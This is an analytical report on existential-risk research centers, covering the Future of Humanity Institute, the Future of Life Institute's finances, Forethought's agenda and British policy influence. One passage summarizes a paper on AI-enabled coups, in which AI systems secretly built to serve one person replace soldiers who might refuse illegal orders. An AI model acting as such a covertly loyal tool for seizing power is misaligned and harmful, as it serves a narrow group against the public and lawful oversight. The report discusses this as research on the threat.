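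The physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, where he has also co-taught a course called "Are We Doomed?" XLab participants joined some of ERA's events in 2023, and ERA concluded that it should share more of its sessions, since adding people did not seem to make them worse.

### What happened to the students?

Some of ERA's former fellows now have influential jobs. Claire Dennis came from climate policy, studied how the United Nations could help govern AI, later worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and is now at Microsoft. Sarah Weiler studied nuclear risk and went on to work on early warnings of conflict for the European Commission. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 people at organizations such as Britain's AI Security Institute and RAND.

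But ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, and it chose those 27 because they work on the risks of advanced AI. The list doesn't show what the other 170 or more are doing. When ERA profiled six alumni in 2023, it said that they were not a representative sample and that the profiles did not prove the program's impact.

Even a complete list would not show how much fellowships help, because they choose people who are already able and interested, and many of them would have found similar work anyway. Iyngkarran Kumar thought it highly likely that he would not have had his next job without ERA. Yet he had already spent much of two years learning about the risks of AI, organized a reading group and written a dissertation on how neural networks work. He may be right, but we can't tell how many others like him succeeded without a fellowship.

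A fellowship program could test whether it leads people to work on catastrophic risks by drawing lots among similarly promising applicants and following both groups for several years. Suppose that three years later 60% of the fellows were working on these risks, compared with 50% of those who missed out. With 30 people in each group, that would be 18 against 15, which could easily happen by chance. To detect a difference of this size reliably, the program would need nearly 400 people in each group. Several programs could pool their results, but they would have to agree beforehand on which jobs to count.

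### What would settle the choice of host?

Teams that have changed hosts provide some of the best evidence, because much of their staff and subject stays the same. Sandberg says the AI governance team that left Oxford in 2021 has since had great success as the Centre for the Governance of AI. However, interest in AI governance grew enormously soon afterward, so the team might also have thrived at Oxford if the faculty had let it hire.

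A fairer test would compare the team before and after the move, looking at how long it took to fill a post and how much of each grant it spent on time. Coefficient Giving could make the same comparison across many groups, since it has funded both universities and independent organizations for years. It would have to include groups that closed, because small independent institutes can disappear with little notice, and comparing only the survivors would make independence look safer than it is.

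These figures would measure how much universities slow their centers down, but not how much a university's name helps a center. Researchers could test that by sending officials the same briefing, with a university's name on some copies and an independent institute's on others, and counting how many officials in each group asked for a meeting.

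## Whether to study many risks or concentrate on AI

A center has to choose which risks to study. Many researchers who once studied several risks now work mostly or entirely on AI, and the Future of Humanity Institute's publications show roughly when this change began.

### How far has the field moved toward AI?

The Future of Humanity Institute left a list of its key papers on its website, sorted by subject. The list has 58 papers, excluding three that Bostrom wrote before the institute opened and counting only once a paper that appears twice. The table treats a paper as AI work if the institute filed it under AI safety or AI governance.

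| Years | Papers on the list | AI safety or governance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 2011–2015 | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| 2016–2020 | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| 2021–2024 | 13 | 4 | 31% |

The institute's governance team left in 2021, and two of the other papers from its last years are about digital minds, so the fall after 2020 doesn't mean that the institute lost interest in AI. Adding those two papers brings the share to 46%. The institute also chose the list itself, so these figures are better evidence of which work it was proud of than of how its staff spent their time.

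The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's new publications in 2021 were all about AI, but it has since partly returned to other subjects. All 47 research grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015 and 2018 were already about AI. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk still studies a range of risks, though the student fellowship nearby has narrowed to AI.

The wider literature is still varied. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) examined 3,437 documents and grouped those that cited the same sources. They found ten clusters, which largely matched the major risks, and recommended more collaboration between them. A field can therefore cover many risks even if most of its members each study only one.

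### The case for concentrating

The simplest argument for concentrating on AI is that there may not be much time to reduce the risk. Forecasters shortened their estimates during 2026, and several now expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years. Work on other risks can wait more easily. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at 1 in 10,000 per century, so postponing all work on volcanoes for ten years would expose humanity to a risk of about 1 in 100,000. If most of the danger from AI falls within the same ten years, postponing work on AI would give up nearly all of that work's value.

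AI may also be the largest risk. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, a summary on the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb, describes a study that compared solar flares, supervolcanoes, deadly pandemics and misaligned AI. The study concluded that AI most likely poses the greatest danger but acknowledged that research on such events is necessarily speculative.

Specialists can also do work that generalists can't. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that research on the subject had grown significantly since 2015 but that there was a severe lack of work on concrete policies. Filling that gap took detailed knowledge. The 2024 paper on controlling computing power, for example, required knowing who makes the chips, how many a large model needs and how quickly algorithms improve. A researcher who also had to follow virology and missile defense would have struggled to keep up.

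However, the best use of the next dollar depends on how much is already spent on each risk, as well as on the size of the risk. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of it. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the risk divided by current spending on it. Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so the next dollar does more good on AI until AI receives three times as much money as pandemics, and more good on pandemics after that. One of the field's main funds gave about 86% of its 2025 grants to AI, which suggests that some donors may be past this point. Someone who thinks that money reduces the risk from AI more easily, or that Ord's figure for AI is now too low, would accept a higher ratio of AI spending to pandemic spending.

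### The case for breadth

Methods developed for one risk often help with another. In 2011 Bostrom published a general theory of information hazards, meaning true information that can cause harm. In 2019 biologists at the Future of Humanity Institute used it to think about when to publish research that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The institute's work on observer selection began with particle colliders, and researchers later applied it to nuclear war.

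Two of the four AI papers on the institute's list from 2021 to 2024 are about nuclear history. In one, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it. Governments considering a treaty on AI will face similar disputes over inspections and over who gives up an advantage first. Zaidi and Dafoe published this work through the AI governance program, so even a specialized group can learn from another field if it hires the right people.

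Centers have sometimes studied a wider range of risks because of a funder's interests. According to Sandberg, the reinsurance company Amlin supplied about 20% of the Future of Humanity Institute's funding between 2005 and 2016. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a new danger by relying on the same few catastrophe models, since one error could hurt the whole industry. In 2015, the institute helped develop a method for scoring this risk. Sandberg says the project was not a natural fit for the institute, but the question now looks relevant to AI, because banks, hospitals and armies may come to depend on the same few systems.

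Work on other risks has also lost funding. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would wind down its nuclear program. FTX's founder had made pandemics a priority for his charitable fund, which disappeared when the company collapsed. When a subject loses a major funder, the remaining work may become more valuable, because no one is left to do the easiest useful projects.

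The strongest reason to study many risks may be that researchers are bad at predicting which will matter most. In an informal survey at the institute's 2008 conference, the median participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the same chance for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. A funder who had to choose one subject that year could reasonably have chosen nanotechnology, which has since made much less progress than AI. By studying both, the institute could shift its effort when the evidence changed.

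But Eliezer Yudkowsky was already concentrating on AI before the institute opened. A funder who had backed only him would have reached the right subject sooner, though the same strategy would have failed with most other people who were sure they had found the greatest danger.

Governments also need to compare risks. RAND (2024) assessed AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes together at the request of the US Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency. Six specialists could each explain why their own risk was serious, but someone would still have to compare the risks on a common scale.

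### Where the Future of Humanity Institute's people went

AI governance made the most successful move. Within a few years of Dafoe's team becoming the Centre for the Governance of AI, the field had grown from a small group at Oxford into a worldwide network of think tanks. Dafoe went on to work on strategy and governance at Google DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of influential people. Jade Leung, another early member of the team, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.

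Most technical researchers went into AI research elsewhere. Ough writes that after leaving Oxford, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Owain Evans and two of the institute's research scholars built a widely used test of whether models' answers are true. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI.

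*Media resources and contact information* lists Bostrom as the founder and director of research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. It became a registered company in August 2023, eight months before Oxford closed the institute where he had spent 19 years protecting slow, open-ended thinking. He told Ough that *Deep Utopia*, published in 2024, might be his last book, because books take years to write and shorter projects are better suited to a time when general AI may be close.

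Ord wrote about nearly a dozen kinds of risk in *The Precipice*, but he now works mainly on AI, as a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Sandberg has moved toward broader work. He joined the new Mimir Center in Stockholm, which studies long-term futures, and has been finishing *Grand Futures*, a very long book about the physical limits on what advanced civilizations could achieve.

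| Research at the institute | Where it continued |
|---|---|
| AI governance | Centre for the Governance of AI, other think tanks and AI companies |
| Technical AI safety | AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits |
| Effects of automation on jobs | Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work |
| Shared models in insurance | Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford |
| Digital minds | Eleos AI, a nonprofit that Robert Long runs, and others |
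| Copying brains into software | Neuroscientists and a small specialist community |
| Biological risk | No single successor; alumni work for funders and biosecurity groups |
| Macrostrategy | Bostrom's new organization and Forethought |
| Alien life and the limits of civilization | Mainly Sandberg and individual collaborators |
| Observer selection and very small probabilities | No dedicated team |

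Research that a company or government could use generally found an institution to support it. Work on observer selection has no obvious customer, although anyone estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster may need it. If no one did this work, the loss would be hard to notice, because a subtly wrong risk estimate looks much like a correct one.

This record supports using broad centers to find new subjects and specialized ones to develop them. Dafoe's team needed a place to start when few funders had heard of AI governance, and it grew much larger after leaving the institute. But this is one institute's history, and people tend to remember the ideas that succeeded. To know how well this approach works, we would also have to count the ideas that failed.

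### Forethought and the "intelligence explosion"

Forethought, a nonprofit that William MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started in mid-2024, may be the closest thing to a new Future of Humanity Institute. They name the institute as an inspiration in *Forethought: a new AI macrostrategy group*. They want to stay small, take strange ideas seriously and let senior researchers choose their own questions. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought planned for about 13 staff in 2026, or 16 if it raised more money.

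Some of the same people are involved too. Fin Moorhouse, a research fellow at Forethought, was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's program for research scholars, writes for Forethought about AI tools that could help people reason and cooperate. Ord has also written for it, and MacAskill, who co-founded the Global Priorities Institute, left his post at Oxford to join Forethought.

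MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set out the reasoning behind much of this work. They think that even well-aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals people intend, would force people to make many important decisions very quickly. They object to the view that everything depends on alignment because AI will take over if we fail to align it and solve our other problems if we succeed.

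They start with how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort increases by about 4% a year. Each year, companies run AI on about 2.5 times as much computing power, and efficiency improvements let each unit of computing power do about ten times as much work at a given level of ability. Together, these increase the amount of AI labor about 25-fold a year.

Suppose AI one day does as much research as all human scientists, one unit each. If human research then grew by 4% a year and AI research grew 25-fold, humans would contribute 1.04 units a year later and AI 25. After two years, AI would contribute 625. This calculation leaves out that the models would probably also have become more intelligent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the trends to slow, but still think AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

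They illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times faster. The United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would not think any faster, so they would have to make decisions about new weapons and forms of government in a tenth of the usual time.

The calculation measures research effort, and more effort does not always produce faster results. If scientists spend a tenth of their time waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up, research can go at most ten times faster, however many AI researchers there are. If they spend a quarter of it waiting, the limit is four times. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that fields such as drug development and particle physics will advance more slowly than mathematics. A century of progress in a decade is therefore possible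 only if, on average, slow experiments delay research very little, or if AI finds ways to replace them or run many at once.

Ord's article for Forethought, "The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions", examines how fast AI could progress if it helps to build better AI. He shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. For example, if the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of rounds would fit into two years. If no round can take less than a month, only five would fit. Progress could still be extremely fast, but its speed would depend on practical matters such as how long it takes to train a model.

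### Why prepare before AI can help?

An obvious objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse is that people should leave these problems to superintelligent AI, which will handle them better. They accept this for some problems, such as drug discovery, where there is little point in spending large sums on today's methods if AI will soon do the work far more cheaply.

But some dangers could come first. In "AI-Enabled Coups", published by Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize a country. A leader now needs soldiers and officials to obey, and some may refuse an illegal order. AI systems loyal to the leader could replace them. A developer could also secretly build AI that served one person, or an official could keep the most powerful systems for personal use. After a successful coup, the people who controlled the best AI would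 have no reason to use it to help restore democracy.

Other opportunities disappear once the outcome is clear. Suppose China had a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and the winner would control everything. China might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, and the United States might prefer a guaranteed 80% to an 80% chance of everything, because even part of such enormous wealth would be worth a great deal. Both could gain by agreeing now to share, but once one side had won, it would have little reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the difficult part is making such a promise credible.

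They recommend starting on several problems now. Governments could let civil servants use the best AI, and companies could decide what a model should do if a president gave an order that might violate the constitution. Countries could also agree on a warning sign, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that gradual progress would not leave everyone waiting for a clearer signal.

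### Is Forethought a return to breadth?

Forethought covers more subjects than most AI safety groups. Its *Our research* page lists 82 pieces, and the 12 at the top deal with military power, AI's ethical character and space, among other topics. In one of these, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse estimate a 5% chance that whoever first expands into space will gain a decisive advantage. A Forethought article from September 2026 proposes putting a superintelligent guard on every probe that leaves the solar system, to stop distant colonies from starting disasters that nobody on Earth could prevent.

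But 11 of those 12 pieces are about AI, and most of the agenda depends on AI progressing very fast. That assumption looks much more plausible than it did in 2024, but the agenda leaves out anything that could kill billions of people without AI. A researcher at Forethought might study how AI could lead to larger nuclear arsenals, but is less likely to study how two governments could go to war by accident with the weapons they already have.

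Some of its best work still shows why AI specialists need people from other fields. A safety researcher could make an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly without realizing that this obedience would help the owner stage a coup. Political scientists have long studied why soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and their findings suggest what could go wrong when machines replace the soldiers.

Forethought may also start new fields and let them become independent, as the old institute did. Its job notice *Operations Associate / Manager* describes plans to help people found separate projects based on its research. If those projects succeed, they will probably be specialized, like the Centre for the Governance of AI.

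### What would show that breadth still pays?

Researchers could test whether broad centers notice dangers that specialists miss. A few broad centers and a few AI groups would each list ten risks they thought others were neglecting. Five years later, judges who did not know who wrote each list would decide which risks had become important. To pass, the broad centers would need to have listed some important risks that the AI groups missed, without false alarms making up most of their lists.

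Researchers could run another test on the documents that Jehn and colleagues collected. They could match each paper that draws on two or more of the ten clusters with a paper of the same age from a single cluster, then compare how often the two kinds of paper led someone to change a risk estimate or a safety plan. Counting citations would not be enough, because a paper that covers several subjects has more potential readers to cite it.

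Donors and governments could test the value of a risk comparison more directly by recording how they plan to divide their money before reading it, then checking whether they change the plan afterward. If emergency planners already know that a comparison won't change how much they spend on pandemics and volcanoes, they would do better to pay for more research on either risk instead.

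## Who pays, and what depends on it

A center that can't find money for a subject will usually stop studying it, however important its researchers think it is. Each of the six centers has raised money from several sources, but at any one time most have depended heavily on one or two.

| Center | Largest known source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2016 | Oxford Martin School | About 60% of the total |
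| Future of Humanity Institute, 2017–2018 | Open Philanthropy | £14.9 million in two grants |
| Global Priorities Institute, 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $2.3 million |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2022 | Future of Life Institute | $1 million |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | Up to £10 million over ten years |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2020 | Gordon Irlam | $250,000, in a year with a budget of about $300,000 |
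| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Lightcone Foundation | $45.2 million, or 99% of income |

### The Oxford institutes

According to Sandberg's figures, the Future of Humanity Institute raised a little over £4 million in its first 11 years. That total apparently excludes research grants, such as the European Union's money for studying human enhancement. The Martin School gave £2.5 million, or about 60%. The insurer Amlin supplied about 20%, and a few private donors together supplied about another 20%. Amlin paid only from 2013 to 2016, so its share in those years must have been well above 20%.

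The shortage of unrestricted funding could make itself worse. Sandberg quotes an old comment explaining that the staff had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less important work as a result. That work might then discourage private donors, whose money would have let the institute stop doing it.

Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, about three and a half times as much as the institute had raised in those 11 years. Much of the second grant went unspent because the faculty limited hiring. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large sum.

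Open Philanthropy also gave the Global Priorities Institute $2.3 million in 2022. The institute closed three years later and never said why, so we don't know whether money was a factor.

### Where Buterin's gift went

The Future of Life Institute once had to persuade donors to give every year. In 2020 it took in about $482,000, according to tax filings on ProPublica. Open Philanthropy granted it $176,000 that year, equal to more than a third of its income.

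In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the institute Shiba Inu tokens that unexpectedly brought in about $500 million. The cryptocurrency began as a joke, and its developers had sent him the tokens unasked, for publicity. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits, puts the gift at $665.8 million. Both figures can be right, because accountants record a gift at its value on the day it arrives, and the tokens could have sold for less later. The institute's 2021 tax filing shows a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold. If all of that loss was on Buterin's tokens, they brought in about $542 million.

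The Future of Life Institute's net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) fell from $537 million at the end of 2021 to less than $12 million a year later. Its *Statements of Financial Position* show how this happened.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2022 | 537.1 |
| Donations, dividends and interest | +4.4 |
| Grants to other charities | −372.7 |
| Its own programs and management | −6.3 |
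| Investment losses | −150.8 |
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | 11.6 |

(The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The institute's investment losses were very large, but it gave away more than twice as much. Half of the grant money went to two foundations it had just created. Kindora, a website that copies grant lists from tax filings, lists grants of $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organizations. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the foundations reported receiving exactly these amounts in 2022, according to Siviq and Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*.

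Kindora's list also includes much smaller grants the institute made in 2022, such as $1.1 million for conserving biodiversity. It gives no recipient for about $180 million, nearly half of that year's grant money.

The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) disclosed much less than the institute's accountants did. It put spending on the institute's activities at $4.4 million and described five grants worth about $3.7 million. It said that Buterin's gift served partly as an endowment but didn't mention either of the new foundations.

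### An endowment held by another foundation

The institute moved much of its endowment to the Lightcone Foundation, which sends some of the money back each year. At the end of 2022, the foundation had no employees and held $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities. It is a different organization from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong.

Four of the institute's directors, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, made up the foundation's whole board. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married. The foundation told the tax authorities that only one of the four was independent, presumably Tallinn, since the institute paid the other three.

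The table compares what the foundation gave the institute with what everyone else gave. It combines the accounts for 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024, and the grants listed in Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*.

| Year | From the Lightcone Foundation | From all other donors | Institute's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.25 million | $624,714 | $16.3 million |
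| 2024 | $21.05 million | $86,620 | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $36,821 | $46.2 million |

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 report that one donor supplied 99% of its income. That donor was the Lightcone Foundation, which the accounts list as a related party, meaning an organization linked to the institute through shared directors or control. Most of the money came from a grant the institute itself made in 2022, and before that from Buterin. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show that the institute depends on an outside donor's continued support. The institute's *Finances* describes the same arrangement as covering the gap between income and spending from "funds functioning as an endowment".

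The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 and gave $26.7 million of that to other charities. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, three times as much as the year before, and $5 million on payroll. It ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at its 2025 rate of spending, so it now depends on continued funding from the foundation.

The foundation can't fund the institute at this rate forever. Universities usually spend 4% or 5% of an endowment each year so that it will last. Kindora puts the foundation's assets at $174.4 million, and 5% of that is less than $9 million. The foundation gave the institute five times as much in 2025. If it kept giving that much and its investments didn't grow, the money would run out in about four years. Spending so quickly makes sense if the next few years will decide how governments treat advanced AI, as the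 institute believes. But the institute would then need new donors, because all its other donors in 2025 together covered only about seven hours of its spending.

### Cambridge, Tallinn and FTX

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has combined gifts with research grants. Tallinn paid for its early work, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation later supported a large project on extreme technological risks. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $1 million grant in 2022, and public money now pays for the staff member who helps civil servants use research. With so many sources, the center is less likely to collapse when one donor leaves. But each research grant pays for one project and ends on its own date, so someone always has to be applying for the next one. The Leverhulme Centre instead had one grant, which paid for ten years of work and is now running out.

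Tallinn co-founded or has supported most of the organizations outside Oxford, and he also provides much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. If he lost interest or his fortune shrank, several organizations could run short of money at the same time.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 showed how quickly such money can disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million that year, much of it to work on AI and pandemics, and its entire staff resigned within days of the collapse. Some groups that had already received FTX money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's lawyers can try to recover gifts for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return almost $27 million. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new longtermist grants while it assessed the effects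 of the collapse.

FTX's collapse seems to have harmed the six centers mostly indirectly. The Future of Humanity Institute already had money it couldn't spend, so the collapse didn't leave it short, but it lost a possible backer for a move out of Oxford. The Future of Life Institute had its endowment, and the Cambridge centers had research grants. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was the most vulnerable because it raised money from year to year and now had more competition for the remaining donors. Its team shrank after 2022, but Baum blames funders' preference for work on single risks, a preference that began long before FTX failed.

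### Do donors steer the work?

Donors might influence research in three ways. They can choose which centers and subjects to support, researchers can censor themselves to avoid upsetting a donor, or a donor can tell a center what to do. Critics of donor influence often treat these as one problem, but the evidence for each is very different.

There is good evidence that funding affects which topics these centers study. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute turned to AI when Irlam paid for that work, and the Future of Humanity Institute studied insurers' risk models for Amlin.

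Work that a funder has steered can still be valuable. The Martin School's second round of funding was for studying the effects of future technology. It led Carl Frey and Michael Osborne to develop a new way of estimating which jobs machines could do, which they used to estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk. Sandberg notes that people cited the figure widely and often misunderstood it.

Donors can also shift a field's priorities by choosing which centers to fund, even if no center changes its plans. Suppose ten centers of the same size spend 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their money on AI, for an average of 55%. If donors support only the five that spend the most on AI and the others close, the average rises to 80%.

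A donor can advance its priorities without restricting its grants by choosing a center that already shares them. After Open Philanthropy's grants, the Future of Humanity Institute expanded its work on AI governance and biological risks, both priorities for the foundation. But Bostrom had written about the dangers of AI and engineered viruses in 2002, long before the foundation existed, so the overlap doesn't show that the money changed his views.

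Self-censorship is harder to demonstrate. When Cremer and Kemp published "Democratising Risk" in 2021, they said senior researchers had told them privately that criticizing leading effective altruists could cost them funding. This is evidence that some people were afraid, but not that any donor punished a critic. By contrast, David Thorstad attacked longtermists' arguments while working at the Global Priorities Institute, which depended on longtermist donors, and the institute published his work. However, it may be safer to criticize a philosophical argument than a donor's judgment or the way a movement is run.

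An anonymous survey could estimate how many researchers have held back criticism for fear of losing funding, even if they didn't trust the people running it. Each researcher would secretly toss a coin, answer "yes" if it came up heads, and otherwise answer truthfully. Nobody could tell what an individual "yes" meant. If 60% said yes, about 50 points would come from the coin and 10 from the half who answered truthfully, which would mean about 20% had held back criticism. With 200 researchers, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the survey could do little more than distinguish a rare problem from a very common one.

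Direct instruction is the form of donor influence with the least evidence. Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute came with a spending schedule, but outside experts judged the proposals. Buterin, the institute's largest donor, has no role in its decisions. When he criticized its campaigning in March 2026, the institute explained its reasons and continued. Conventional research funders often give more explicit instructions. The European Union's grant for studying human enhancement, for example, required the Future of Humanity Institute to produce specified work.

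Tallinn has both donated to the Future of Life Institute and served on its board since it began. The institute says he has one vote out of five and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. It refuses money from AI companies, including Anthropic, but Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, which gave him a financial interest in a company the institute grades. Outside experts give those grades, and there is no evidence that his investment affected them. The institute could still help readers judge whether it did by listing his interest next to the grades.

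### What a center loses when it no longer needs donors

A center with a large unrestricted gift can say things that would frighten other donors away. The Future of Life Institute also refuses money from governments and large technology companies, so it can't be accused of being influenced by their money when it asks governments to restrict those companies. The Leverhulme Centre would find it harder to refuse such money because it is asking companies for donations.

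A center that has to raise money must explain its work to donors who can turn it down. After helping to pay for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, for example, Open Philanthropy published a critical review of them. Few donors are this thorough, and some are poor judges of research, but a center that expects such a review has a reason to prepare good answers.

No outside donor now has that kind of power over the Future of Life Institute. Buterin can criticize it but can't take his money back. Auditors check whether its accounts are fair, not whether it spent the money wisely. Most American charities also have to show broad public support to avoid the stricter rules for private foundations. The institute avoids those rules without passing that test because it is a "supporting organization" tied to another charity.

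The institute's directors therefore have unusual freedom to spend a large amount of money, including on themselves and their own projects. The institute paid its directors nothing in 2020. In 2025 it paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees. The institute and the Lightcone Foundation have also given at least $16 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded. The directors' pay may be reasonable for an organization of this size, and improving the news was part of the plan that Buterin supported. But four of the institute's five directors also run the foundation that funds it, so hardly anyone without a stake in these decisions had to approve them.

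The institute could restore some outside control without giving up its independence. The Lightcone Foundation could appoint a majority of directors who have no other role in the institute and take no pay from either organization. It could also hire outsiders to review the largest grants every few years and publish their findings, as Open Philanthropy did when the institute still needed its money.

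## What influence the centers have had on governments

Donors pay for this research partly because they hope governments will act on it. Centers often report which officials they have briefed and which documents mention them, but neither tells us whether a government did anything differently. We can separate four grades of influence:

- **Being heard:** officials or legislators listen to the center's researchers.
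- **Being cited:** a politician or an official document repeats the center's ideas.
- **Having a proposal adopted:** a government does what the center recommended.
- **Changing the outcome:** the government would not have done it otherwise, or would have done it later or less well.

The first two are easy to check, while the last requires guessing what would have happened without the center. Even a prominent citation can be weak evidence of influence. Boris Johnson cited Ord in a September 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly, comparing humanity to a 16-year-old and repeating Ord's remark that we are just old enough to get into serious trouble. But the speech was about climate change, which Ord considers a much smaller existential risk than AI or engineered pandemics.

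### Britain and "Future Proof"

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made 19 recommendations to the British government on AI, biological threats, risk management and research. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which published the report, and several contributors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The report omits climate change and nuclear security because officials already gave them much more attention.

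The recommendations in "Future Proof" that included a price would have cost about £53 million a year, plus £3 million for a prize. The report estimated that COVID-19 cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. If a disaster that expensive happens once a century on average, the measures would pay for themselves by preventing about one in 56 such disasters.

One of the main proposals was to appoint a government Chief Risk Officer. Ord's *Three lines of defence* had recommended the underlying system to a House of Lords committee as best practice in industry. Under it, departments would manage their own risks, a central risk officer would oversee them, and independent auditors would check the whole system.

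The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) called for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience led by a Chief Risk Officer. The committee that produced the report had close ties to CSER. Rees was one of the committee's 12 members, and two others, Lord Browne and Lord Triesman, were visiting researchers at CSER. At least four of the committee's 85 witnesses came from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre.

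"Future Proof", which had come out six months earlier, may have influenced the committee's proposal. But the committee supported the proposal with evidence from other witnesses, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the former minister Oliver Letwin, who both wanted an independent body to hold the government to account. Letwin had also endorsed "Future Proof", so it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

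The government agreed with much of the committee's report, but the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) said officials had already "identified separately" many of the improvements. It promised only to consider the proposal for a Chief Risk Officer further. Governments have a reason to claim good ideas as their own, but officials were also reviewing their own failures during the pandemic.

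The UK government's Resilience Framework, published in December 2022, created a head of resilience, a ministerial subcommittee and an annual statement to Parliament, but no Chief Risk Officer. Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records a minister saying that Rees had "fathered" the committee's report and confirming there would be no new independent body. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the changes in its *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework*, but said the head of resilience would need much more power and independence to do a Chief Risk Officer's job. The government had also begun assessing some risks five years ahead instead of two, while the think tank wanted 15 to 25 years for the most extreme ones.

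Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman had given the committee a likely reason for this caution. A disaster that happens once a century has only about a 5% chance of happening during a five-year parliament, so a minister who pays to prevent it will usually have no visible benefit to point to.

| Recommendation in "Future Proof" | Estimated cost | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer, separate oversight and better risk assessment | £8.3 million a year | Head of resilience and a longer risk assessment; no Chief Risk Officer |
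| Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer | £1 million a year | The government set up a council with this name in 2023 |
| Computing power for AI safety and other beneficial research | £35 million a year | The government announced a much larger public computing program in 2023 |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | None given | Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control |
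| Screen all DNA orders for dangerous pathogens | None given | The government published voluntary guidance in 2024 |

Several of these match well, but a match doesn't show that "Future Proof" was the cause. Britain and its allies described human control of nuclear weapons as their long-standing policy. The biosecurity council is the closest match, and the UK government's *Biological Security Strategy* listed it as a new commitment. But Britain had set up a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council about a decade earlier, so officials could have come up with the idea and the name themselves.

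CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience praised the UK government for allocating £1.5 billion a year to its 2023 biological security strategy. According to the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), 14 departments and agencies now use a shared system for tracking biological threats. The pandemic probably explains most of the funding, since any government might have spent more on biosecurity after COVID-19. Britain's 2018 strategy had also already covered laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

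Cambridge students also helped start a parliamentary group for future generations, an informal body of members from different parties. *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* lists several policy successes but also describes how fragile the group was. The group had nobody to run it from January 2024, lost its registration that March and did not hold events again until November 2025. Its inquiry into long-term policymaking interviewed senior decision-makers but never published a report.

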